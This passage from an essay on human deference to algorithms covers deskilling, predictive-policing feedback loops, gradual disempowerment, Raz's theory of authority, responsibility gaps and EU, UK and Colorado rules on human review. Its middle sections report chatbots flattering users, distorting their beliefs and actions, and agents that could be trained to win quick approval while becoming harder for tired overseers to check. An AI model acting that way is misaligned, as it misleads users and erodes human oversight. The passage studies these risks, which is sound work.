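Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be temporary and strongest while doctors are still using AI on other days. But their trial could have missed a real loss of skill. The inexperienced doctors reached the last phase about 17 months after the first, so growing experience could have hidden some decline. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

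Sánchez considers the Polish finding a signal that needs confirmation rather than a demonstrated effect. That seems right, especially since the average number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy did not change.

### Why Go players got better

The evidence about thinking skills is even less settled. Mitchell and colleagues review studies that link regular use of AI to weaker critical thinking and lower vigilance, but much of this evidence is self-reported. They also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions. This could simply mean that the writers were doing less of the work at the time. If they still wrote or reasoned worse after they stopped using the model, that would be evidence of lost ability.

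The board game Go is the clearest case of people improving after machines overtook them. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. According to *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of human moves was fairly stable until a free program of the same type came out in early 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off two points higher in less than two years. Young players improved most. Players in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, so the program was probably the cause.

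Some of this improvement was imitation. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that people have chosen the same moves as such programs much more often since 2017. Researchers also tend to use a Go program to judge moves, which favours players who copy one. But imitation doesn't explain all of the improvement, because *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes a marked increase in new openings over the same period.

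Go players study with the program but have to play their matches without it, so they need to understand, or at least remember, what they learned from it. They soon find out whether they do. An office worker usually has a decision aid on the screen all day and seldom faces such a test. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls games a rare example of machines changing how people solve problems, so it would be unwise to expect the same in welfare offices.

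How people use the machine seems to make a large difference, even when the subject and software are the same. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did much better in practice, but on a later exam without it they scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

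### Skills worth giving up

People are often better off letting a tool replace a skill. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how chatbots affect their users, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values.

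A doctor's loss of skill may do little harm while the AI system is working. In an invented example, the system finds 80 percent of adenomas, a doctor working alone finds 70 percent, and their misses are unrelated. Together they miss 20 percent of 30 percent, or 6 percent, so they find 94 percent. If the doctor's own rate falls to 50 percent, together they still find 90 percent. The detection rate therefore drops by 4 percentage points when the system is on and 20 when it is off. A clinic that almost never has to work without the system might reasonably accept that.

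The result is worse if the doctor stops searching wherever the system has made no mark. Then the doctor and the system together find only the 80 percent that the system finds alone. A driver can notice a GPS error by looking at the road, without knowing any astronomy, but noticing that software has missed an adenoma takes the same skill as finding one. People can safely let a skill go if they have another way to tell when the machine is wrong, but many professional decision aids don't give them one.

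### Two districts with the same crime rate

An algorithm can also affect the records people would need to challenge its output. Some police forces use software to predict where crime will happen, send patrols there, and feed the crimes those patrols discover back into the software. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a mathematical model to prove that this feedback loop can send police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

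A hypothetical city can illustrate the problem. Its two districts, North and South, have equal amounts of crime, and each patrol shift discovers one crime wherever it goes. North starts with 60 crimes on record and South with 40, perhaps because of an old crackdown in North. The city has 100 shifts a month, and the software divides them in proportion to the crimes on record.

In the first month, officers discover 60 crimes in 60 shifts in North and 40 crimes in 40 shifts in South. The totals are now 120 and 80, so North still has 60 percent and gets 60 shifts again. After a year the totals are 780 and 520. The original imbalance has not shrunk, and 13 times as many records now appear to support it. If the software instead sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, after a year North has 1,260 crimes on record and South still has 40.

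An officer who suspects that South has just as much crime cannot prove it from these records. Small real differences in crime can also produce a growing gap in patrols. If officers find an average of 1.1 crimes per shift in North and 1 in South, dividing patrols in proportion to recorded crime gives North a slightly larger share every month, until its share approaches 100 percent.

The city can fix the problem in this example by comparing crimes per shift, which are equal in the two districts. Ensign and colleagues similarly correct the data before the software receives it, so that it can learn the true rates. Reports from residents also weaken the loop, because people phone the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, but they don't eliminate it. Suppose North has 10 percent more crime than South, and residents report 55 crimes a month in North and 50 in South. North would settle at about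 55 percent of the patrols, although it has 52 percent of the crime.

The model leaves out the possibility that patrols deter crime. A police chief using a paper map and last year's arrest figures could also create the same loop without any software. The problem extends beyond policing. If the investigations that follow high scores in Allegheny County lead to some foster placements that would not otherwise have happened, the tool will have partly caused the outcomes it predicted.

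### Bias that passes through people

A machine's bias can also get into later data by changing how people judge things for themselves. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, people briefly saw a group of faces and judged whether the faces were more happy or more sad overall. They chose "sad" about 53 percent of the time, and an AI system trained on their answers chose it about 65 percent of the time. When new participants worked with that system, their own judgements also shifted towards "sad".

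The system exaggerated the bias because a program that can't reliably tell two kinds of picture apart makes the fewest mistakes by guessing the more common answer. A slight bias in its training data can therefore become a strong bias in its answers. The participants also contributed to the amplification. Glickman and Sharot found much less of it when people interacted with other people, partly because of how participants perceived AI, and those who absorbed the bias were often unaware of it. Being open to a system's influence can also help people, since those who worked with an accurate system became more accurate.

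If the new participants' answers were used to train another system, the bias could grow again. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that something like this may happen with language models, which learn from human writing and increasingly influence the people who produce it. Developers can try to filter machine-written text out of their training data, but that would not remove what people have picked up from machines and written themselves.

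Mitchell and colleagues describe a related, potential loop for AI agents. Developers commonly treat people's ratings and approvals as evidence that a system did well, and train the next version on them. But an approval is informative only if users approve good plans more often than bad ones. If tired users approve 93 percent of both, training on their approvals will reward whatever gets a plan approved quickly, such as a confident summary that is easy to skim. Later versions could then be harder to check, which would tire users further.

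They argue more broadly that people who oversee agents gradually lose the skills they need to do it. Developers who supervise coding agents become less familiar with the code they are supposed to review and struggle to fix even simple problems in it. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas people using an agent have to authorise actions while a plan is already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

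Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, which gives the objection some support. If experience simply made people worse overseers, we would not expect them to interrupt more. However, experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, in which more goes wrong.

### A million and a half conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of lost control in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to oppose a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting jobs ahead of wildlife when she cares more about wildlife,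 or draft a public comment that she sends without noticing that it misstates her position.

Since transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, they mostly measured the potential for such harm, using another AI model to rate each conversation. According to a summary by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work, severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild potential for each type appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

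Signs of actual harm were rarer. About 0.048 percent of conversations contained evidence that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and 0.018 percent contained evidence that a user had acted against their own values. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". Both percentages are probably too low, because most people who regret taking a chatbot's advice have no reason to tell the chatbot.

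The AI model's ratings were rough. More than 95 percent fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so "moderate" and "severe" counted as agreement. The fourth step of the argument requires that the same person hand over more control over time, but the study looked at single conversations, so it can't show whether this happens. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users chose to rate, but that could reflect changes in who rates conversations or in what they use Claude for.

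More worryingly, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Anthropic reports that approval fell below the usual level where users seemed to have acted against their values, but stayed high where they had acted on false beliefs. Training a chatbot only to earn good ratings could therefore make this problem worse. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises experimental evidence that supports this concern. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues found that flattering chatbots made people less willing to repair conflicts with others, while increasing their trust in and dependence on the chatbot.

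### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from individuals to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests as well as they do because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's labour. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, even if it doesn't care about their welfare. If AI replaces most human labour, governments and companies will have less need to look after people, and people with less income and bargaining power will find it harder to make them do so.

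This can happen without any machine seeking power. A firm that has people check every decision will be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't, so it must either stop checking or lose business. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over. A hospital that expects software to read all its scans in ten years has little reason to train radiologists now. Ten years later, it will have too few radiologists to manage without the software, even if the software is worse than expected.

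Loss of influence in one area could then spread to others, such as when companies that profit from replacing workers use the money to shape regulation. Kulveit and colleagues believe this process could end with people permanently unable to influence what happens to them, or even to meet their basic needs.

Competition might correct some of this instead of driving it. If a clinic's software misses tumours, patients can go elsewhere and the vendor has a reason to improve it. But that works only where the people who suffer from bad decisions can see the harm and leave. A defendant can't choose a different court, and people who buy health insurance usually learn how their insurer decides on rehabilitation only when they need it. Competition also does little to correct a fault in software that every competitor has bought from the same vendor.

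*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped, people would keep the jobs that machines still could not do, and the bargaining power that comes with them. AI has kept improving quickly since Kulveit and colleagues wrote, so this assumption is probably not the weakest part of their argument. It is harder to know whether voters, unions and governments would fail to respond over many years while they still had the power to.

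Researchers have so far done little direct measurement of lost control across a society. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that it is still unclear how widely people let AI make consequential decisions for them, since most studies record willingness or self-reported use rather than what people did. Kulveit and colleagues mention that workers have received about 60 percent of American GDP for more than a century, a share that should fall if they are right. A long fall would be a sign that the economy was coming to depend less on people.

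## When deferring is legitimate, and who answers for the result

People hand over control every day to pilots, pharmacists and tax advisers, and are mostly better off for it. Kulveit and colleagues assume that people lose something important when they stop steering the institutions around them. The last step of the takeover argument is that handing decisions to a machine is a loss worth preventing. That step fails if the people affected do at least as well as before and somebody with actual control answers for the mistakes.

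### Raz's conditions

The best argument for deferring comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another" and answers that an authority is legitimate when it serves its subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on political authority quotes his central condition, the "normal justification thesis". Under this thesis, A has authority over B if B is likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to her by accepting A's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

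The directives should rest on reasons that B already has, which Raz called dependence. B has reason to pay a fair share towards roads and schools, and a good tax law sets the amount. A's directive replaces B's own weighing of those reasons rather than adding to it, which Raz called pre-emption. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member who accepts the board's authority does not weigh the rule against how much fun a slide would be, because the board has already taken that into account.

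Raz added an independence condition, under which a directive does not bind a person when deciding for herself matters more than deciding well. A team of government psychologists might choose better friends for a man than he would, but he should still choose his own.

### A doctor who should never override

Suppose a hospital's program picks the right treatment for 950 of 1,000 patients. A doctor overrides it in 60 cases, correcting its mistake in 20 but choosing the wrong treatment in the other 40. If she never overrode it, 20 more patients would get the right treatment.

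She had reasons to treat patients well before the program existed, and she would follow those reasons better by treating its output as binding. If she picked the 60 cases by weighing the output heavily and overriding it only when she felt sure, that approach would not help. So the program seems to pass Raz's test, and she should set aside her own opinion of each patient.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this view "AI Preemptionism" and rejects it. The program may not have considered something the doctor knows, and its good record may lead her to assume that it has. If the program gives no reasons, a doctor who discards her own is left with none. Lange thinks she should treat the output as a strong reason and weigh it alongside her own. She should defer by default, but reconsider if the case is outside what the program was validated for, the program shows bias or recurring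 errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or she has evidence that the program plausibly missed.

In practice the two views differ less than they appear to. Suppose a program gets a yes-or-no diagnosis right 95 percent of the time and a doctor 80 percent, with unrelated errors. They will disagree in 23 cases out of 100, and the program will be right in 19 of those. A doctor who weighs both track records correctly will therefore side with the program in every disagreement, so her own opinion will never change the decision. It can do so only if she can recognise a group of cases in which she is more accurate than the program. If she is right 99 percent of the time in that group and the program is still right 95 percent of the time, she will be right in 84 percent of their disagreements there.

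Lange's exception is appealing because it lets her act on evidence the program missed. Its weakness is that doctors who wrongly override a program usually think they have such evidence too. The bail judges whose overrides increased misconduct also had information the algorithm lacked.

Raz allowed people to depart from a directive in clear cases, provided they did not reopen the question every time. *Against Deference to Authority*, an article about law, argues by his own standard that an automatic but overridable habit of obeying the state would probably produce better results than excluding one's own reasons altogether. A doctor with that habit would routinely follow the program, but stop if it prescribed penicillin to someone wearing an allergy bracelet. This is probably the most defensible form of deference, though it catches only errors that are obvious to someone who isn't looking for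 them.

Under Raz's test, an algorithm can also have authority over some people and not others. The program has no authority over a colleague whose overrides help her patients. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the algorithm would have had authority over about nine in ten judges, at least in predicting misconduct. But a judge could hardly tell from experience whether she was one of them, because nobody learns what the defendants she detained would have done if released. This matters because Raz requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani argues that Raz's conditions at best give people grounds to act as if it were legitimate.

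### Does the doctor owe the program anything?

A person can have good reason to follow advice without owing the adviser obedience. The philosopher Stephen Darwall imagines a client who would do better financially by following an adviser's every instruction. It would still be strange to say that the adviser is entitled to demand this, or that the client must answer to the adviser for refusing.

One reply on Raz's behalf is that the client is free not to care about money. A doctor has to care about her patients, so she may well have a duty to follow a program that treats them better than she can. But she would owe that duty to the patients, not to the program. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, separates theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A program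 with an excellent record may have theoretical authority over diagnoses, but practical authority seems to require more. The philosopher Nathan Adams would require an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise the responsibility that comes with issuing directives. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) raises the possibility that authority requires a capacity for moral responsibility, which AI systems arguably lack, but leaves the question open.

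A hospital can meet Adams's conditions by testing the program, ordering its doctors to follow it for certain illnesses, and withdrawing the order if patients do badly. The doctors would then be deferring to the hospital, which seems no more objectionable than following its hand-washing rules.

### Reasons that citizens cannot assess

Patients and hospitals want much the same thing, but courts and tax offices coerce people who disagree with them, and those people may reasonably ask for more than good results. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms structure and limit people's part in public decisions. He does not mean a robot takeover, and he thinks such systems can have many good qualities.

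His argument has two premises. A legitimate public procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for either. He models it on David Estlund's argument against "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Estlund argues that even if experts would decide better, their rule is illegitimate if they can't justify it in terms citizens can follow.

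Danaher considers a program that selects taxpayers for audit. The tax office might tell those selected only that the program picks likely evaders. He thinks this does not treat citizens as moral equals, who should be able to scrutinise the factors behind the selection, though they need not see every line of code.

People who care mainly about outcomes reject the first premise. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) describes a proposal by the law professor Eugene Volokh to let AI systems replace judges once a panel of expert lawyers finds the systems' opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges. In Volokh's view, "what matters is the result, not the process". Tasioulas points out that such a system might reach decisions that conform to the law without applying the law. The losing side would then learn little from a persuasive opinion about why it lost.

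Human judges are opaque too, since their written reasons may not be their real ones. Those reasons are useful even if they are incomplete, because the losing side can show an appeal court that a stated reason is legally wrong, whatever actually moved the judge. Judges are also inconsistent, which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call "noise". A judge may be harsher after his football team loses, and some judges are always harsher than others. In Virginia, an offender's sentence depended heavily on which judge heard the case. One algorithm for the whole state would remove that variation, but any mistake in it would affect everyone.

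The second premise is true of some algorithms and false of others. A prisoner could check Burgess's parole forecast, a simple count of factors, by hand, but could not check a parole board's impression of him that way. Danaher accepts that designers could in principle make systems easier to follow, but expects trade secrets, machine learning and complex interactions between programs to make this very hard. In *Lecture I* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar doubts that the most powerful AI systems could satisfy even a basic requirement of publicity. These are good arguments against using an inscrutable system in court, but weak arguments against using a points table.

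Opacity also matters less where people can measure results. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar makes this point about medicine, where researchers can test a machine's guidance in randomised trials, but warns that the point does not generalise widely. Lazar adds that justifying a decision shows only that it was permissible, and that citizens are also entitled to know that the proper body made it by a proper procedure.

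Danaher doesn't think that people should simply resist algocracy. Revenue agencies are often short of staff, and a program can find patterns of tax evasion that their officials miss. He also discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Zarsky suggests that privileged majorities may dislike automated profiling because they could no longer count on officials to favour them. Danaher stops short of endorsing this, because programmers can build the same biases into the code.

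### Being owed a human judgement

Tasioulas begins with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. The one who treats slaves rushes from patient to patient and prescribes without explanation. The one who treats free citizens asks about the illness, teaches the patient what he can, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Plato's speaker prefers the doctor who explains, partly because patients then cooperate and partly, it seems, because this is how one free person should treat another.

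In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that dignity entitles people to have some decisions about them made by a person. When a court sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for treatment that would save him, he deserves a decision from someone who understands what it means for his life and takes responsibility for it. Susienka argues that a machine can do neither, even if it always reaches the right answer, and that people who hand over such decisions also degrade themselves, because they stop exercising their own moral judgement.

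Making software more accurate doesn't rebut this argument, but Susienka supports it with a weaker claim, that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. A patient choosing between an operation that kills 1 percent of people like her and one that kills 20 percent would be foolish to ignore the figures just because they describe other people. A human doctor's experience also comes largely from other patients.

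The value of recognition is harder to judge when it conflicts with accuracy. Suppose human judges would jail 30 more harmless defendants per 1,000 than a program would. Those 30 might not think that a judge's full attention made up for a month in jail. Many of them would not get that attention anyway if their hearings were as rushed as those that Angelova and colleagues studied. A judge could use the program and still take the decision seriously, which would give defendants some recognition and some of the program's accuracy. Susienka doubts that many judges would do this, given the pressure to conform. If she is right, keeping a judge who signs without reading does not protect defendants' dignity, and her objection to full automation applies equally to that arrangement.

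### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, also thought that better machines would not settle whether people should defer to them. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes his view that "there are some acts of thought" that only humans ought to attempt, however intelligent machines become. According to *Judging Computation* (2024), he accepted that computers could make judicial and psychiatric judgements, but held that nobody should give them the task.

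His reason rests on a distinction between deciding and choosing, which Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises. Deciding is a calculation, so a computer can be programmed to do it, but choosing takes judgement, which draws on compassion, wisdom and other things that no calculation includes.

This distinction still allows some risk scores. Estimating how likely a defendant is to miss court is a calculation, but someone has to choose how much risk justifies jail. A legislature that sets a cut-off makes that choice for thousands of defendants at once. The cut-off leaves no room for mercy in a particular case, like the leniency that Virginia's judges showed to young offenders. But the same judges were less lenient with Black defendants than with white defendants who had equally high scores. Anyone who defends human choice because it allows compassion has to accept that people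 show it unevenly, or find a way to correct them.

### Whose autonomy?

In 1970 the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued that every rational person has a duty to act on her own assessment of right and wrong, and so may never obey an order just because it is an order. One reply is that a person keeps her autonomy when she uses her own judgement to decide that someone else's is better, as a driver who has been drinking does when she gives her keys to a sober friend.

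In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that professionals who use decision aids need both competence and values that are truly their own to be autonomous. Like Sharma and colleagues, they accept that some skills are worth giving up, but they worry about professionals losing the ability to judge when the machine has gone wrong. A radiologist who sees a patient breathing during an MRI scan knows that the image will be inaccurate, but an AI system usually gives her no comparable sign that it is failing. A professional's values might also shift without her noticing. After years of using a score that predicts rearrest, for example, a judge might come to think that the risk of rearrest is all that matters in a bail decision.

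A professional's wish to decide for herself is a poor reason to give other people worse decisions. A surgeon has no right to lose more patients because she enjoys using her own judgement. Raz's independence condition protects the patient better than the surgeon, since the patient may refuse an operation that any program or doctor would recommend. Buijsman and colleagues' point about failure signs is a much stronger argument than the surgeon's wish to decide, because patients suffer when she can't tell that the machine is wrong.

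### The defendant did not choose the system

Raz's test can justify a judge's deference to a risk score if following it helps her act better on the reasons that apply to her. That does not show why the defendant she jails should accept the result, because her deference does not by itself help him act on his own reasons.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano gives an extreme example of orders that are useful to follow but not legitimate. George, an opponent of the Nazis, agrees to run one of their chemical weapons factories because he knows he will do it badly and so slow production. He serves his own reasons best by following their orders, so on Raz's test the Nazis seem to have authority over him. One way to avoid this absurd conclusion is to say that authority can exist only within a minimally just system.

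In a court, the system includes the people who set the rules. Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) argues that only people with the authority to do so within the institution should exercise power. If a vendor's engineers choose the cutoff score at which the software recommends jail, they are making part of the bail policy, though no voter or legislature appointed them. If a legislature adopted the same cutoff after a public debate, the defendant would have less to complain about, even though his score would be the same.

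*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* argues that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional, but should examine whether the person judged can understand and question the decision. Some researchers propose telling people what would have to change for them to get a different result. This could help a loan applicant who can pay off a credit card, but not one rejected for something he can't change. It also leaves the lender's idea of a good borrower unquestioned.

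Defendants do not choose human judges either, so a lack of consent cannot by itself count against using an algorithm. But if the judge simply approves the algorithm's score, defendants lose someone who can act on their objections.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Suppose the hospital's program misses a tumour and the patient dies. The doctor followed the program because the hospital told her to. The hospital relied on good test results, and the engineers could not have predicted this particular mistake. Philosophers usually hold someone responsible for an outcome only if that person helped cause it and understood enough to have prevented it. It is hard to find anyone here who meets both conditions. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, writing about machines that learn, named this problem the "responsibility gap".

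The gap is smaller than it first appears. Nobody foresaw this patient's death, but the hospital knew that the program would miss some tumours and chose to use it anyway. The hospital can answer for that choice, for the instructions it gave its doctors and for how closely it monitored the results, just as a bus company answers for its buses' brakes. The problem is worse when an institution buys a system without testing it, because then nobody has tried to find out what they are responsible for.

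In practice, people often find someone to blame. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that here the system is protected at its operator's expense.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. A presidential commission found that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but that poor training, unclear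 procedures and the design of the control room had contributed to those actions. Someone who heard only that the operators had cut back the water would probably have blamed them for the whole accident.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung, whom Susienka quotes, warned in 2019 that people supervising algorithms could end up in the same position. An analyst with 20 seconds to approve a target, or a doctor who signs insurance denials in batches, can easily be blamed for mistakes. Both bear some responsibility, since they could refuse to sign off. But their superiors, who decide how long a review takes, have more control over how many mistakes get through.

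### Who feels responsible, and whom others blame

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how much choice people need before they feel responsible. They had 274 participants oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, six actions appeared, and participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. It always left the right action available, except in the last emergency, when every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their own responsibility, the AI's and the developer's on a seven-point scale.

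People with only one available action felt much less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. The number of actions accounted for about 36 percent of the variation in how people ranked on feeling responsible themselves, but only about 4 percent of the variation in how they ranked on holding the AI responsible. People who felt less responsible mostly did not shift that responsibility to the AI or its developer.

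The restriction also improved people's decisions only when it left them a single action. So in this task, the design that prevented the most crashes also made people feel least responsible. Participants could always reject the remaining action, but they rejected all the actions they were offered in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

The people with several actions are the more worrying group, because they felt responsible even after a crash that none of the available actions could have prevented. A company could therefore make its staff feel responsible by giving them a few meaningless options, and Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices". The experiment tested narrowing people's options, which is more forceful than giving advice. It suggests that people who see a recommendation but can choose an alternative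 will still feel responsible, although volunteers steering an imaginary drone may not feel as a judge or a doctor would.

Feeling responsible may not make people act. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on what leads drivers of self-driving cars to take back control. Drivers generally accepted responsibility, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to intervene in an emergency. Drivers who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough of the road to take over.

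Observers tend to blame the human. In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. People mostly blamed whichever one had made a mistake, but when both had, they blamed the machine less. Mistakes made with decision aids are likely to be shared in this way, with the software giving a wrong answer and the person failing to catch it.

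Blame can also depend on whether the person followed the machine's advice. In a study published in 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. The researchers varied whether an AI system had recommended the standard dose or an unusual one, and whether the doctor had followed the recommendation. Participants judged doctors who accepted a recommendation for standard care more favorably than those who rejected one. Rejecting a recommendation for unusual care did not protect doctors in the same way. A doctor whose patient needs an unusual dose therefore takes a greater legal risk if the AI system has recommended the standard one.

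## Meaningful human review in law and in design

Many laws protect people from automated decisions by giving them a right to human involvement. To apply such a law, a court has to decide whether a human was really involved, and legal systems do this in quite different ways.

Suppose a recruiter has 200 applications for one job, and software gives each applicant a match score out of 100. An applicant called Dana gets 41. The recruiter might read her CV and work samples, look at the score and reject her. Or the recruiter might reject everyone who scored below 60 without opening a file, in which case Dana would get the same email.

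### When a decision is "solely" automated

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based "solely" on automated processing. Its preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Article 22, which contains the right, allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An employer that relies on a contract or consent must still let the applicant give her side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

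If "solely" were read literally, an employer could avoid Article 22 by having someone click a button after each rejection. European data protection authorities ruled out such token reviews in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Dana therefore has a claim if the recruiter never opened her file, but probably not if the recruiter read it.

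Two companies can also split a decision between them so that neither seems to have made it automatically. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her.

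The ruling could help Dana even if the recruiter glanced at her file, because the vendor that produced her score may count as having made the decision under Article 22. But the court did not define "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. That rate of agreement cannot show how much the lender relied on the score.

Uber closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and argued in court that employees had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this review was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what the employees knew or were qualified to judge, and nobody had talked to the drivers. Two years earlier, a lower court had accepted Uber's description of the same review. The outcome of such a case therefore depends largely on how much proof the court demands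 from the company, which holds nearly all the evidence.

Britain has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act only partly defines "meaningful". Anyone who applies the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can add detail later. The Act also permits more automation. An employer that uses no sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, can generally reject Dana by software alone if it tells her it has done so and offers her a human review afterwards. An EU employer would first need to qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22.

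### Making oversight possible

The EU's AI Act regulates the software, so its rules on human oversight apply whether or not the recruiter opened Dana's file. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include recruiting tools. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that they must be able to monitor the system for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance".

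These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date for the Act's list of high-risk uses as 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers AI used in employment.

Article 14 mostly covers what the company that builds the tool must make possible. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on the builder neglects two causes of the bias, the system's design and the context in which people use it, and that a duty to enable "awareness" will be hard to enforce. A vendor can put a warning about over-reliance on every screen, but the employer decides how long the recruiter has for each application. A separate article does require the employer to choose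 overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who work through apps. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under the directive, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can demand a written reason and a review. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their software, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job, including overriding the software. This protection addresses the penalties that make people approve decisions they believe are wrong, though a platform could still undermine it by giving each overseer too many accounts to check.

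### Colorado's presumption

On 19 November 2026 Colorado's attorney general adopted rules under which employers have to show that a score did not matter. The rules implement a state law on software that "materially influences" important decisions about people, including those about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public benefits. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) quotes the statutory definition, under which an output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and "affects the outcome".

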